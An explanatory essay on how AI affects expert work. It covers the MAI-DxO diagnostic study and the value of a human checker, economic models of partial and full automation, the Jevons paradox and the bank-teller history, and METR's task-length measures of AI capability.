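In October 2026 the journal *Science* published Microsoft's study of MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system that asks for information, orders tests and revises its diagnosis as results come in. Microsoft AI announced the results in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), the system correctly diagnosed 83 percent of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians correctly diagnosed 36 percent with textbooks and online references, and 22 percent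 without them. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80 percent and physicians scored 47 percent.

The study compared MAI-DxO with individual physicians but did not test a physician working with MAI-DxO, so it does not show how many errors a checker would correct or introduce. MAI-DxO's 17 percent error rate leaves room for improvement, but a check would raise accuracy only if the physician were about five times as likely to correct a wrong diagnosis as to overturn a right one. A physician who overturned 10 percent of the correct diagnoses would need to fix 49 percent of the wrong ones. That looks difficult for someone who solves 36 percent of such cases alone, but nobody has measured it. The comparison also left out specialist teams, although specialists would see many of these patients in a hospital. The cases were simulations, so the scores do not show whether patients would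 do better.

### What people might add that the tests omit

Defenders of the human check reply that these experiments leave out much of its purpose. People know things the machine doesn't, somebody has to be responsible, and real work contains rare failures that a test set misses.

There is good evidence that the radiologists had useful private information. Clinical history made them more accurate, and even among X-rays to which the AI gave similar probabilities, their estimates were higher for patients who had the condition. But the AI lacked this history largely because privacy rules and the effort of preparing records made it hard to include in training. A hospital can remove part of the radiologists' advantage by giving a newer system the notes and lab results, and MAI-DxO already requests such information. Information that patients reveal only in person is harder to give an AI. *Scalable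 Evaluation of Medical AI* also cites a study of outpatient care in which clinicians made more practical and cost-effective plans than a conversational AI.

Accountability is a separate argument for a human check, because a person can be responsible for a result without improving it. Sánchez notes that an identified, licensed clinician answers for an unaided decision, while developers, the institution and the user share responsibility for an AI's output. None of these trials measures the value of that accountability. Laws and insurers may well require a signature for a long time, which would keep some experts employed, but signing would not take many hours. If the signature is the only reason for the check, a change in liability rules could end it.

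Rare failures are potentially the strongest argument for keeping a human check. Suppose one output in a thousand contains a disaster costing $1 million, in addition to ordinary errors. If a checker costs $15 per output and spoils 1 percent of correct outputs, at a loss of $1,000 each, she covers these costs by catching only 2.5 percent of the disasters. A test with a few hundred cases would probably contain at most one disaster.

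It is uncertain whether people catch even that many. In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI*, physicians made very few harmful changes after seeing AI advice, and one rejected advice to start thyroid medication before a test had confirmed the diagnosis. But *AI Consilium* describes an experiment in which deliberately biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not fix the problem. Sánchez cites studies in which readers' accuracy fell sharply when the AI was wrong, including one with physicians who had training in AI. He also describes a sepsis warning system whose poor performance went unnoticed in routine hospital use until outside researchers tested it. Long stretches without errors may dull attention further, a problem airline pilots know well.

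Missing advice is harder to notice than bad advice because a checker reading a sensible-looking plan has to think of what isn't there. In Wu and colleagues' benchmark, AI systems made potentially severe errors in 2.9 to 24.6 percent of cases, and more than 80 percent of those errors were omissions. The risk of omissions is a good reason to want a second opinion, but that opinion needn't come from a person. General-purpose models in the same benchmark did better when several worked on a case together, so an expert's check now has to improve on both a second model's check and no check.

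## What changes when the last human task is automated

If one AI model checks another's work better than an expert does, a firm has good reason to stop asking the expert to do it. If checking was her last task in the workflow, the workflow is then automated end to end. Until then, machines that take over parts of her job can raise the value of the part she keeps. In most economic models of this switch, her wage and labour's share, the part of output that goes to workers rather than the owners of machines, both end up lower than they were shortly before.

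### Machines in one sub-task or in both

Jakub Growiec's *Automation, Partial and Full* (2020) has the simplest version. A task consists of two complementary sub-tasks, and people and machines can replace each other inside each one. Stripped down further, with *X₁* and *X₂* as the amounts of the two sub-tasks that get done, output is

Y = 4 ÷ (1/X₁ + 1/X₂)

The 4 only sets the units, so that one worker with no machines who splits her time evenly between the two sub-tasks produces 1. Output can't exceed four times the amount of the second sub-task, however much of the first the firm has.

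Suppose one machine does as much as one person in the first of two sub-tasks but cannot do the second. The firm puts its *K* machines on the first and its *L* workers on the second, and output is 4KL/(K + L). If machines can do both, the firm spreads people and machines evenly over the two, and output is K + L. In a competitive market, the wage is the output that one more worker would add.

| Machines per worker | Output per worker, one sub-task automated | Wage | Labour's share | Output per worker, both automated | Wage | Labour's share |
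|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 50% | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 3.00 | 2.25 | 75% | 4 | 1 | 25% |
| 9 | 3.60 | 3.24 | 90% | 10 | 1 | 10% |
| 99 | 3.96 | 3.92 | 99% | 100 | 1 | 1% |

When one of the two sub-tasks is automated, the wage rises as machines are added, toward a ceiling of 4. That is the most an extra worker can add when machines do the automated sub-task in unlimited amounts. Labour's share rises toward 100 percent, because an extra machine eventually adds almost nothing. When both sub-tasks are automated, machines change from complements to substitutes for workers, and an extra worker adds exactly what an extra machine adds, whether there are three machines or 99. As machines are added, output grows without limit, the wage stays at 1, and labour's share falls toward zero.

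Machine owners have a reason to automate the second sub-task when there are many machines per worker. With nine machines per worker, automating it raises output from 3.6 to 10 and the owners' income from 0.36 to 9. With one machine per worker, it raises neither. So the same build-up of machines that pushes up the wage also increases the reward for replacing the worker.

### Wages can fall before the last task goes

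In Growiec's model, the wage doesn't fall until machines take the second sub-task. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, find that it can start falling earlier. They use AGI (artificial general intelligence) to mean AI that can do every task people can. They split work into many small tasks, such as making sense of a student's question, and rank them by how hard they are for a machine, ideally measured by the computation each takes. An automation index marks the hardest task machines can do. As the index rises, Φ, the share of tasks machines can do, goes from 0 toward 1.

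Machines spread out over the tasks they can do, so each of those gets K/Φ machines. People spread out over the rest, and each of those gets L/(1 − Φ) workers. As long as the automated tasks are better staffed, labour is scarce and a worker earns more than a machine does. The two are equal when

Φ = K/(K + L)

Beyond this threshold, too few tasks that only people can do are left to occupy everybody. Some people return to tasks that machines can also do, where a worker is worth one machine. With nine machines per worker, the threshold is 90 percent. The next table keeps nine machines per worker throughout, and its 50 percent row is Growiec's case, in which one of two sub-tasks is automated.

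| Tasks automated | Output per worker | Wage | Labour's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.00 | 100% |
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.24 | 90% |
| 68% | 6.5 | 4.33 | 67% |
| 80% | 9.0 | 3.24 | 36% |
| 90% | 10.0 | 1.00 | 10% |
| 100% | 10.0 | 1.00 | 10% |

Wages peak when people still do about a third of the tasks. Automating a task raises wages through the productivity effect, but it also pushes displaced workers into the remaining tasks, which lowers wages. Early on, the remaining tasks can easily absorb them. Once 80 percent of tasks are automated, each further percentage point removes a twentieth of the tasks people still do, and the crowding outweighs the productivity effect. Automating the last tenth of tasks doesn't change wages at all, because they have already fallen.

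Korinek and Suh give a harsher example, with ten machines per worker and tasks that are poor substitutes for one another. Wages rise steeply until machines do about 83 percent of the tasks, then fall by about 85 percent before machines do 91 percent. When wages stop falling, there are still about a tenth of the tasks that only people can do.

This complicates Amodei's picture of a job that is 90 percent automated. If the whole economy were 90 percent automated, with nine machines per worker, the wage would be back to what it was before there were any machines. With 99 machines per worker and the same level of automation, it would be about 30 times higher, since the threshold would have moved up to 99 percent.

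### The race between automation and investment

The number of machines matters as much as what they can do. Automation raises the return on machines, so people invest more, and the larger stock makes labour scarce again. Korinek and Suh treat wages as the outcome of a race between automation and this investment.

They first assume that some harder task always remains. With the values they use in their simulations, faster automation speeds up wage growth as long as the share of tasks that need people shrinks by less than 9 percent a year. Between 9 and 18 percent, wages still grow, but faster automation slows their growth. Above 18 percent, automation outpaces investment, and wages fall to their minimum and stay there. Through investment, their simulated economy can grow by 18 percent a year, far faster than real economies do, so the actual limits are probably lower.

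Their simulations start from an economy in which machines already do 61 percent of tasks and workers get 66 percent of income. If the human share of tasks shrinks by 1 percent a year, output and wages both grow at roughly 2 percent, much as they have in the past. If machines take over all tasks within 20 years, wages rise slightly and then collapse before automation is complete. If it takes five years, wages collapse after about three. In a fourth scenario, AI automates a large block of work quickly but leaves a long tail of hard tasks. Wages collapse there too, but around the ninth year there are enough machines for labour to become scarce again, and wages start to grow.

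Once machines can do every task, no amount of investment raises the wage. In the worked example, the ceiling on the wage is 100 at 90 percent automation and 10,000 at 99 percent, but at 100 percent the wage is 1. This difference between partial and full automation depends on there being a last task to automate. Korinek and Suh think there may be one, since the brain's computing capacity is finite and the difficulty of what it does presumably is too.

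Societies can also reserve some tasks for people. Korinek and Suh mention priests and judges, and calculate that enough of these "nostalgic jobs" could keep wages growing even if machines could do all the work. Holding automation back would also help workers, but the economy would give up a growing share of its potential output. But if production needs something in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, wages have no floor and keep falling as machines accumulate.

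### How long the bottlenecks last

Economists disagree more about when the last tasks will be automated than about what follows. Those who expect a long wait usually point to weak links, tasks so essential that output can't exceed what the scarcest of them allows. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, notes that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert. He concludes that growth won't speed up much until the vast majority of weak links are automated.

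In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) look for weak links in US data and estimate that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. Had the set of automated tasks stayed as it was in 1950, American business would have lost 87 percent of its later growth in total factor productivity, the growth that extra capital and labour don't explain. This is the same pattern as in the left half of the first table, on the scale of a country. Improving machines on a fixed set of tasks raises output only up to a limit, and growth beyond that comes from moving machines on to new tasks.

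In a projection of future automation, annual growth reaches only 2.5 percent by 2075 if AI continues the historical pattern. If AI instead automates the whole economy as fast as the computer industry automated, income becomes infinite (in the mathematical sense) around 2060, but only when the last weak links disappear.

These forecasts rely on preliminary data. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's research tool which tasks were automated in which year, a step they themselves call heroic. The slow forecast also assumes that AI will take over tasks at the pace of earlier machines, which people who expect rapid change deny. It's a good estimate of how long bottlenecks last if AI is a normal technology, but it can't be used to determine whether AI is one.

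*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) considers the end point of automation and gives no dates. Restrepo assumes that AI will eventually be able to do every kind of work with a finite amount of computation, and that the supply of computation will keep growing. He divides work into bottlenecks, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, and supplementary work, which doesn't have to. Producing energy, delivering goods and advancing science are probably bottlenecks, while hospitality, design and academic economics may be supplementary.

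Restrepo's main result is that machines end up doing some of every kind of bottleneck work. His reason is that the number of people is roughly fixed while computation keeps growing. If only people did a certain bottleneck task, the economy would have more and more of everything else and the same amount of that task, and sooner or later it would pay to put machines on it. This is his reply to the objection that people could keep some of the bottlenecks to themselves because of comparative advantage, the principle that two countries both gain if each concentrates on what it does relatively best, even when one is better at everything.

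Once the last human task is automated, a worker's pay depends on how much computation she saves. If a computer can do an hour of an accountant's work for $40, no firm will pay her more than $40 for that hour, and if a better algorithm does it for $4, the limit is $4. People earn the most by doing the task within their skills that is most expensive for a computer to copy. Labour's share of income still goes to zero, because computing power keeps growing while the supply of human labour doesn't. Restrepo cites estimates that a brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ operations a second, that all the world's computers can already do about 10²¹, and that the long-run total might be 10⁵⁴.

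Yet he also finds that average wages end up higher than before AGI, whereas Korinek and Suh find that they collapse. They disagree partly because they use different starting points. In the second table, the final wage of 1 equals the wage with no machines, but it looks disastrous because the wage had first risen to 4.33. Workers will still feel that loss, even though they earn as much as they would in a world without machines.

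Supplementary work offers less protection than it seems to. In Restrepo's model, firms leave these tasks to people because people do them for less than the computation would cost. If pay rose above that cost, machines would take these jobs too. Fortune (2026) reported Restrepo's paper as a prediction that machines will never take most human work because it isn't important enough to bother with, but Restrepo raises this only as a possibility for much of today's work.

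### What the last gains in accuracy cost

A firm deciding whether to automate one more step compares the price of a system with the labour it saves. Martin Fleming, Neil Thompson and colleagues at MIT argue in a 2026 working paper that this comparison often favours stopping short of full automation. Krass quotes Fleming's summary in *How Much Will AI Impact Tomorrow's Workforce?*: "Partial automation is pervasive across all of these tasks".

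In their model, the firm chooses how accurate its system should be, from useless to as good as its staff. The benefit is the labour saved, which they measure by how much uncertainty the system removes. Suppose a worker sorts images into eight equally likely categories, which amounts to three yes-or-no decisions per image. A system that reliably narrows the choice to two categories leaves her one decision, so it saves two-thirds of her time.

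The benefit rises in proportion to the uncertainty removed, but the cost rises faster, because each improvement takes more data, longer training and a larger model than the one before. Fleming and colleagues measured this by adapting an image-recognition model to new tasks in 80 different set-ups. For a choice between two categories, a modest set-up saved about 80 percent of the human time. One with four times the data, five times the training steps and a model 20 times as large saved 91 percent. With 500 categories, the same upgrade raised the saving from 35 to 75 percent. At some point the next improvement costs more than the remaining labour, and the firm keeps a person to do that work.

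To apply this to real jobs, the researchers surveyed 3,778 people familiar with occupations that involve visual work, such as inspecting baggage or identifying animals. The answers about how often workers make mistakes set the accuracy that a system has to match. GPT-4o estimated how many separate visual decisions each task involves, and researchers reviewed the estimates. They found that individual firms would find it worthwhile to automate work that accounts for about 11 percent of the pay for tasks computer vision could do. Partial automation makes up 8.4 percentage points of that, and full automation only 2.4. The other 89 percent isn't worth automating for a single firm, mostly because the savings wouldn't cover the cost of building a system.

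The 11 percent figure, the most favourable to partial automation, assumes that every firm builds its own system. Training costs the same however many customers use the result. Fleming and colleagues estimate that if one system serves everyone in the economy who does the same task, 99.6 percent of the exposed pay becomes worth automating, and 95.8 percent is fully automated. They treat that as an upper bound, but if a system serves only one industry group, the total worth automating is still 96.7 percent.

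The finding that the last gains in accuracy cost more than they save holds mainly for a firm that has to pay for those gains alone. Companies like OpenAI and Anthropic sell the same model to millions of users, which is close to the case where full automation makes economic sense. Fleming and colleagues conclude that partial automation is often the long-run outcome. Their calculations support this for specialised tasks with few buyers and many categories, such as zoologists identifying species, but much less for standard tasks such as airport security screening, where nearly all of the visual work is worth automating fully.

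The study counts only saved labour as a benefit, not accuracy above human level, so it may understate how attractive automation is. A firm that can buy a general model good enough for the job also avoids much of the training cost. But visual work is a small part of the economy, and even with a single shared system, the automated work comes to less than 4 percent of all US pay.

### Why firms go after the last task

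Fleming and colleagues count the benefit of automation in proportion to the labour saved, so automating the last tenth of a task is worth a tenth as much as automating all of it. This can be badly wrong for a job. A night guard who has to be there for one alarm a week costs as much as one who watches the screens all night, so a system that does 99 percent of the watching saves no money until it can also handle the alarm.

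Imas therefore predicts that if automating a task costs $10 million, including the software and the work of fitting it into the organisation, companies will spend the money first on jobs with few tasks, including jobs in which AI does little so far.

How much more a firm saves by automating the last task than the first depends on how many workers it has kept. Take 200 workers who each cost $100,000 a year and divide their time equally among 20 tasks. Automating the first task frees a twentieth of their time, worth at most $1 million a year, so the $10 million cost of automating it takes at least ten years to earn back. If the firm keeps all 200 workers and moves their freed hours to the remaining tasks, as in Gans and Goldfarb's model, they all end up working on the last task. Automating it then saves $20 million a year, provided the machine is good enough at it. If the firm instead cuts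 staff as each task is automated, only ten workers are left at the end, and automating the last task saves $1 million a year, no more than the first.

The incentive to automate the last task is therefore strongest where partial automation has helped workers most. Firms kept these workers, and perhaps paid them more, because their time on the remaining tasks was valuable, so a large payroll now depends on very few tasks. A reader commenting on Imas's essay concludes that such jobs will end abruptly, with workers becoming "more and more valuable - until suddenly, you're not." The reader expects firms to wait until tools developed elsewhere can do the other 19 tasks, then automate the last one and close the position.

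Some jobs start out near that point, such as long-haul trucking, where other people usually handle loading and logistics. About 3 million Americans drive trucks, and companies such as Aurora Innovation and Kodiak Robotics already run autonomous ones commercially on limited routes. Many warehouse jobs consist mostly of picking, packing or sorting, and some firms abroad run warehouses around the clock with almost no staff. A management consultant's job, by contrast, has seven or eight distinct parts by Imas's count. Airport screening is closer to consulting, because Fleming and colleagues estimate that computer vision could take over about 24 percent of screeners' working time, leaving the rest to people.

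A related MIT study that Krass describes provides evidence against sudden jumps in what AI can do. Workers with relevant experience made more than 17,000 evaluations of AI output on over 3,000 text-based tasks. AI improved steadily across most kinds of work, with little sign of it going quickly from almost always failing to almost always succeeding. The researchers expect success rates of 80 to 95 percent on most such tasks by 2029, at a minimally acceptable quality, and think this gradual improvement gives workers and governments time to adapt.

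But steady progress on tasks can still change jobs suddenly. A system that improves a little every year at the last task will eventually become good enough that paying $10 million to save $20 million a year makes sense. Employers differ in payroll, wages and what a mistake costs them, so they won't all reach that point in the same year. Thompson also points out that the last stretch of getting a system into daily use takes a lot of separate work. An occupation can therefore take years to shrink even if each employer makes the change in a single decision.

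## Whether cheaper work means more workers

Whether a firm keeps its workers as AI takes over parts of their jobs depends largely on how much more its customers will buy. If 200 workers can each do twice as much, the firm needs all of them only if it can sell twice as much. Supporters of the augmentation claim often expect that it will, because AI makes expert work cheaper and people buy more of what gets cheaper. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, after the nineteenth-century economist William Stanley Jevons. In the classic example, which Imas repeats, steam engines needed less coal for the same work, and coal consumption rose sharply because many new uses became worthwhile.

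### How much demand has to grow

The elasticity of demand, ε, is the percentage rise in the quantity bought when the price falls by one percent. Suppose output per worker doubles and competition passes the whole saving on to customers, so the price halves. Customers then buy 2^ε times as much. Each unit takes half the labour it did, so the labour needed changes by the factor

2^ε ÷ 2 = 2^(ε−1)

At an elasticity of 0.5, the occupation loses 29 percent of its work; at 1, the amount of work stays the same; and at 1.5, it grows by 41 percent. When labour is the whole cost, the occupation grows only if customers spend more in total on the product once it is cheaper.

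Larger productivity gains magnify the effect on employment in either direction. Imas describes a calculator factory whose ten workers go from making one calculator a day each to making ten. If customers want no more calculators than before, the factory needs one worker. If the elasticity of demand is 0.5, it needs about three, and if it is 1.5, it needs about 32.

The formula overestimates employment because it leaves out costs other than labour. If labour is only 40 percent of the price, doubling output per worker cuts the price by 20 percent, not 50. With a demand elasticity of 1.5, the work needed then falls by 30 percent, and keeping everyone employed would take an elasticity of about 3.1. If the firm keeps the saving as profit, the price doesn't change and the work needed falls by half.

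Evidence from single firms can also mislead. A law firm that halves its fees wins clients from other firms, so demand for its services is much more elastic than demand for lawyers in general, and it may hire while the profession shrinks.

### When no labour is left in the product

Elastic demand can save jobs only while each unit of output still needs some labour. Suppose a task takes an expert one hour and costs $100, and the firm can buy a system that does part of it for $5 per task. The table compares total expert hours before and after automation for two elasticities.

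| Expert time per piece | Price | Quantity bought (ε = 1.5) | Expert hours (ε = 1.5) | Expert hours (ε = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes, no system | $100 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 30 minutes | $55 | 2.5 | 1.23 | 0.67 |
| 6 minutes | $15 | 17 | 1.72 | 0.26 |
| 36 seconds | $6 | 68 | 0.68 | 0.04 |
| None | $5 | 89 | 0 | 0 |

With elastic demand, the experts have 72 percent more work than at the start when the system does nine-tenths of each piece. After that, the $5 makes up a growing part of the price, so saving more labour lowers the price too little to keep total hours from falling. In the last row, customers buy 89 times as much as they did at the start, but the experts have no work. If demand were more elastic, customers would buy even more, and the experts would still have no work. Jevons's argument about coal likewise depends on engines burning some of it, so an engine that burned none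 would have given miners no work, however much power people bought.

James Bessen's *AI and Jobs* (2018) is one of the main sources for the hopeful view of demand, but he accepts this limit. He writes that once machines completely replace people in an occupation, demand no longer affects its employment. He thought this would be rare for the next 10 or 20 years. Of the 271 occupations in the 1950 US census, he found that only elevator operators had disappeared by 2010 largely because of automation. But he based his forecast on the AI of 2018, which in his words "fails miserably" at many things people do, so it has held up less well than the rest of the paper.

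### Textiles, steel and cars

Bessen tried to explain why the same industries first gained jobs from automation and later lost them. In the nineteenth century, output per worker in American cotton mills rose nearly 30-fold, but consumption of cotton cloth rose 100-fold. Textile jobs grew fourfold, according to a Slate (2013) article on the same history. Steel boomed similarly after the Bessemer process arrived in 1856, as did cars after Henry Ford's assembly line arrived in 1913. In all three industries, employment grew for more decades than it shrank.

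Employment eventually fell steeply. American mills weaving broad cloth employed over 300,000 production workers in 1958 and 16,000 in 2011. Steelworks went from over 500,000 to 100,000.

Bessen's explanation is that people value different uses of a product differently. Somebody will pay a lot for a first set of clothes, but will buy cloth for curtains only when it is cheap. Suppose the uses for a yard of cloth are spread evenly in value from $0 to $100. At a price of $80, people buy for a fifth of the uses, and a small price cut adds many more, so the elasticity is 4. At $50 it is 1. At $20 people already buy for four-fifths of the uses, and the elasticity is 0.25. If labour is the whole cost, employment rises by 56 percent as the price drops from $80 to $50, returns to its starting level at $20, and falls to 30 percent of that level at $5.

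Bessen fitted a similar curve to consumption per person in each industry and calculated the elasticity at both ends of the data.

| Industry | Early elasticity | Late elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton cloth | 2.13 (1810) | 0.02 (1995) |
| Steel | 3.49 (1860) | 0.16 (1982) |
| Cars | 6.77 (1910) | 0.15 (2007) |

The close fit of the curves is only weak evidence for the model, because long, smooth trends are easy to fit and the type of curve he chose always gives a lower elasticity at a lower price. The estimates can help date the turning point but can't prove that saturation caused it. The model also leaves out substitutes and new products, and foreign competition took more jobs than the model predicts in textiles after 1995 and steel after 1982. Still, employment rises and then falls in the raw data whatever curve he uses, and saturation explains this better than the speed of automation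 does, since productivity was growing fast in both phases.

Any estimate of elasticity therefore holds only for a limited time. Bessen warns that if AI rapidly cuts the cost of services for which demand is elastic today, such as finance or health care, those markets could saturate and start losing jobs as well.

### Cash machines and bank tellers

The favourite modern example of the Jevons paradox is the bank teller. Cash machines did the main part of the teller's job more cheaply. *Why ATMs didn't kill bank teller jobs, but the iPhone did* (Oks, 2026) puts the cost of a transaction at 27 cents at a machine and $1.07 with a teller. MIT IDE (2016), a research centre on the digital economy, reports that the machines arrived in the 1970s and that their number quadrupled between 1995 and 2010, to about 400,000. Yet the number of tellers rose from 500,000 in 1980 to about 550,000 in 2010, although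 they became a smaller share of all workers.

*Tellers, toil and technology* (Bessen, 2015) explains that the average urban bank branch needed 20 tellers in 1988 and 13 in 2004. Needing fewer tellers made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them, and the number of urban branches rose by 43 percent. *ATMs and a Rising Number of Bank Tellers* (Conversable Economist, 2015) notes that Bessen pieced together the data from scattered sources.

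Those figures support a weaker claim than people usually draw from them. With 13/20 as many tellers per branch and 1.43 times as many branches, urban branches would have employed about 7 percent fewer tellers in 2004 than in 1988 (13/20 × 1.43 ≈ 0.93). The new branches made up for most of the loss, and the growth in teller jobs came from other places or other years.

Deregulation was another reason for the new branches. Many states had long restricted where banks could open them. *The Benefits of Branching Deregulation* (Jayaratne and Strahan) counts 14 states that allowed statewide branching in 1975, and by 1990 all but three states did. A federal law that took full effect in 1997 then let banks branch across state lines. *Banks in Space* (Oberfield, Rossi-Hansberg and colleagues, 2024) finds that large banks responded to deregulation by expanding rapidly, mostly by adding branches in new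 places. This happened in the same years that cash machines spread, and some of the branches would have opened without them, so the elasticity of demand for bank branches can't be inferred from the 43 percent increase alone.

### How customers stopped needing the branch

Vice President J. D. Vance still uses bank tellers to argue that technology makes workers more productive instead of replacing them. Oks quotes him telling the *New York Times* that the country has more tellers now than when the cash machine was invented, and replies that this stopped being true years ago. Government surveys of employers show the decline, and the highest count in the table is from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2007*.

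| Survey | Tellers in the US |
|---|---|
| 2002 survey | 526,750 |
| May 2007 survey | 607,960 |
| May 2011 survey | 544,150 |
| May 2019 survey | 442,120 |
| May 2020 survey | 423,570 |
| May 2023 survey | 340,820 |

The number of bank tellers in the United States fell 44 percent in 16 years, and more than half of that decline came before the pandemic. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Tellers* page, updated in August 2026, reports 339,200 tellers in 2025 and projects 294,500 for 2035. The median teller earned $43,030 in 2025, about $8,000 less than the median American worker.

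Cash machines had been everywhere for years by 2007, so they are an unlikely cause. Banking on a phone was new. The FDIC (2024), the agency that insures American bank deposits, surveys households on how they mainly use their accounts. The share that mainly used a phone rose from 5.5 percent in 2013 to 48.3 percent in 2023, while the share that mainly used a teller fell from 33.3 percent to 15.1 percent.

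A customer who deposits a cheque by photographing it in an app needs neither a teller nor a branch. Oks's main point is that the phone made the branch unnecessary, whereas the cash machine took over only some tasks inside it and, by making branches cheaper, led to more tellers. In the formula, teller time per deposit fell to zero for customers who used the app, so making deposits even easier created no more work for tellers.

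Narayanan and colleagues report in *How Technology Hits Our Local Bank Branches* that the number of branches peaked at more than 90,000 in 2010 and has since fallen by roughly 20,000. That drop of about 22 percent is smaller than the 37 percent fall in teller employment between 2011 and 2023, so the remaining branches must employ fewer tellers on average.

*The Decline of Bank Branching* (Narayanan, Ratnadiwakara and Strahan, 2025) gives two reasons to doubt that mergers are the main cause of branch closures, though a bank that buys a competitor may close one of two nearby branches. Before 2010, mergers sharply reduced the number of banks, but the number of branches kept growing because big banks were buying small ones to reach new places. The paper also compares branches of the same bank in the same year, so differences between banks, such as a recent merger, can't explain the pattern it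 finds. Banks closed more branches where customers were educated, owned shares and moved their money when interest rates changed, and such customers take up digital banking early. In the latest years, banks closed about 5 percent of branches a year in the areas most sensitive to interest rates, and under 2 percent in the least sensitive.

This comparison explains which branches a bank closes better than how many close nationwide, so the overall role of phones is partly an inference. *The demise of branch banking* (2023), which covers 3,143 US counties over 26 years, links closures to technology but also strongly to mergers and to banks in poor financial health. Countries that adopted phone payments sooner have lost more branches, up to 90 percent in Scandinavia, which suggests that technology is the main cause. Phones probably account for most of the decline, with mergers and banks' financial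 problems adding to it.

### Demand for software, law and medicine

The claim that AI augments experts depends on the price elasticity of demand, which measures how much more of a service people buy when its price falls. For the experts AI affects most, estimates of it are mostly missing. If a service gets cheaper and sells more, that is only suggestive, because other things raise sales as well. Hospitals order more scans as patients age, for example, and companies buy more software as they move their business online. To estimate an elasticity, an economist needs the price to change for a reason unrelated to demand.

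The RAND Health Insurance Experiment randomly assigned American families to more or less generous insurance between 1974 and 1982, and the estimate usually drawn from it puts the elasticity of demand for medical care at about 0.2. At that value, doubling every doctor's output would cut the need for doctors by 43 percent. But the experiment changed what patients paid, and insurers and governments pay most of the cost of care. A health service with a fixed staff budget behaves as if its elasticity were 1, because at half the price it buys twice as much care and employs as many people as before. Where patients already wait months to see a specialist, cheaper care might shorten the queue rather than reduce the number of specialists, at least at first.

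For legal work the evidence is thinner. Bessen notes that the number of paralegals increased as the market boomed for electronic discovery software, which searches documents for evidence in lawsuits. But lawsuits also came to involve far more electronic documents in those years, so the software may not have caused the increase. Many people with a legal problem never hire a lawyer because of the cost, which suggests that a large fall in fees could bring in many new clients. Companies already have lawyers, so they might not buy many more contracts.

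Programming is perhaps the strongest case for elastic demand, because people keep finding new uses for software. But "one unit of software" is hard to define, so economists can't easily measure its price or how buyers respond when that price changes.

Even a good estimate of how demand responds to price today would be a poor guide to what happens if AI cuts the price by 95 percent. It would describe clients who can almost afford an expert now, but a cut that large would also reach people who want the service much less. Cotton cloth took more than a century to move from the rising part of Bessen's curve to the falling part. If AI lowers the price of expert work much faster than looms lowered the price of cloth, the boom in demand could end within a single career.

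## How much whole work AI systems can do now

How soon AI could reduce demand for experts depends on how much finished work it can produce without them. Most AI benchmarks score single answers, so employers can learn little from them about how well AI would do a job. In the past two years, several groups have tried to test AI on work closer to what clients pay for, such as a working program, an architectural drawing or a research project. The latest scores on these tests range from 16 percent to more than 80 percent, partly because each group defines success differently.

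### Measuring a task by its length

METR, a nonprofit, evaluates AI systems by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured as the time a skilled person needs. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced this measure. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays professionals to do most of them and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent, a model that can use tools over many steps, then attempts each task six times, and a program checks the results.

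METR fits a curve to the results to predict the chance of success at each task length. The 50 percent time horizon is the length at which the predicted chance is one in two, and the 80 percent horizon is the shorter length at which it is four in five. If *H* is the 50 percent horizon and *t* is the time a person needs, the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) are

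(*H* ÷ *t*)^*b*

where *b* sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. Suppose a system has a 50 percent horizon of 40 hours and an 80 percent horizon of 8. The odds at 8 hours are 4 to 1, so 5^*b* = 4 and *b* is about 0.86. On the same curve, the system has a 96 percent chance at a one-hour task and reaches 99 percent only on tasks of about 12 minutes. A system that can do a week's work half the time may therefore be safe to leave alone only on very short jobs.

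The 12-minute figure is rough. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, measuring a 99 percent horizon accurately would take many more very short tasks. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for AI than 2-minute tasks, so the simple curve fits badly in that range.

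The time horizon of AI systems has grown from 2 seconds for GPT-2 to about 2 hours for OpenAI's o3 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, according to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026). By May 2026, METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR published an update with much longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

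These horizons are imprecise, but the trend is more reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) finds that a systematic error in the human times could make any horizon 2.3 times too high or too low, so a 40-hour horizon could be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation of the analysis. At the current pace, an error of that size equals only about four months of progress.

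A model's chance of success can vary widely among tasks near its 50 percent horizon, rather than being 50 percent on each. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. An employer who could identify the tasks it always completes could fully automate those and leave the rest to staff.

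### The same measure on real assignments

METR's tasks have complete instructions and a result that a program can check, but some AI companies have begun to publish figures on messier work. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had an automated "research intern" able to carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judge the results.

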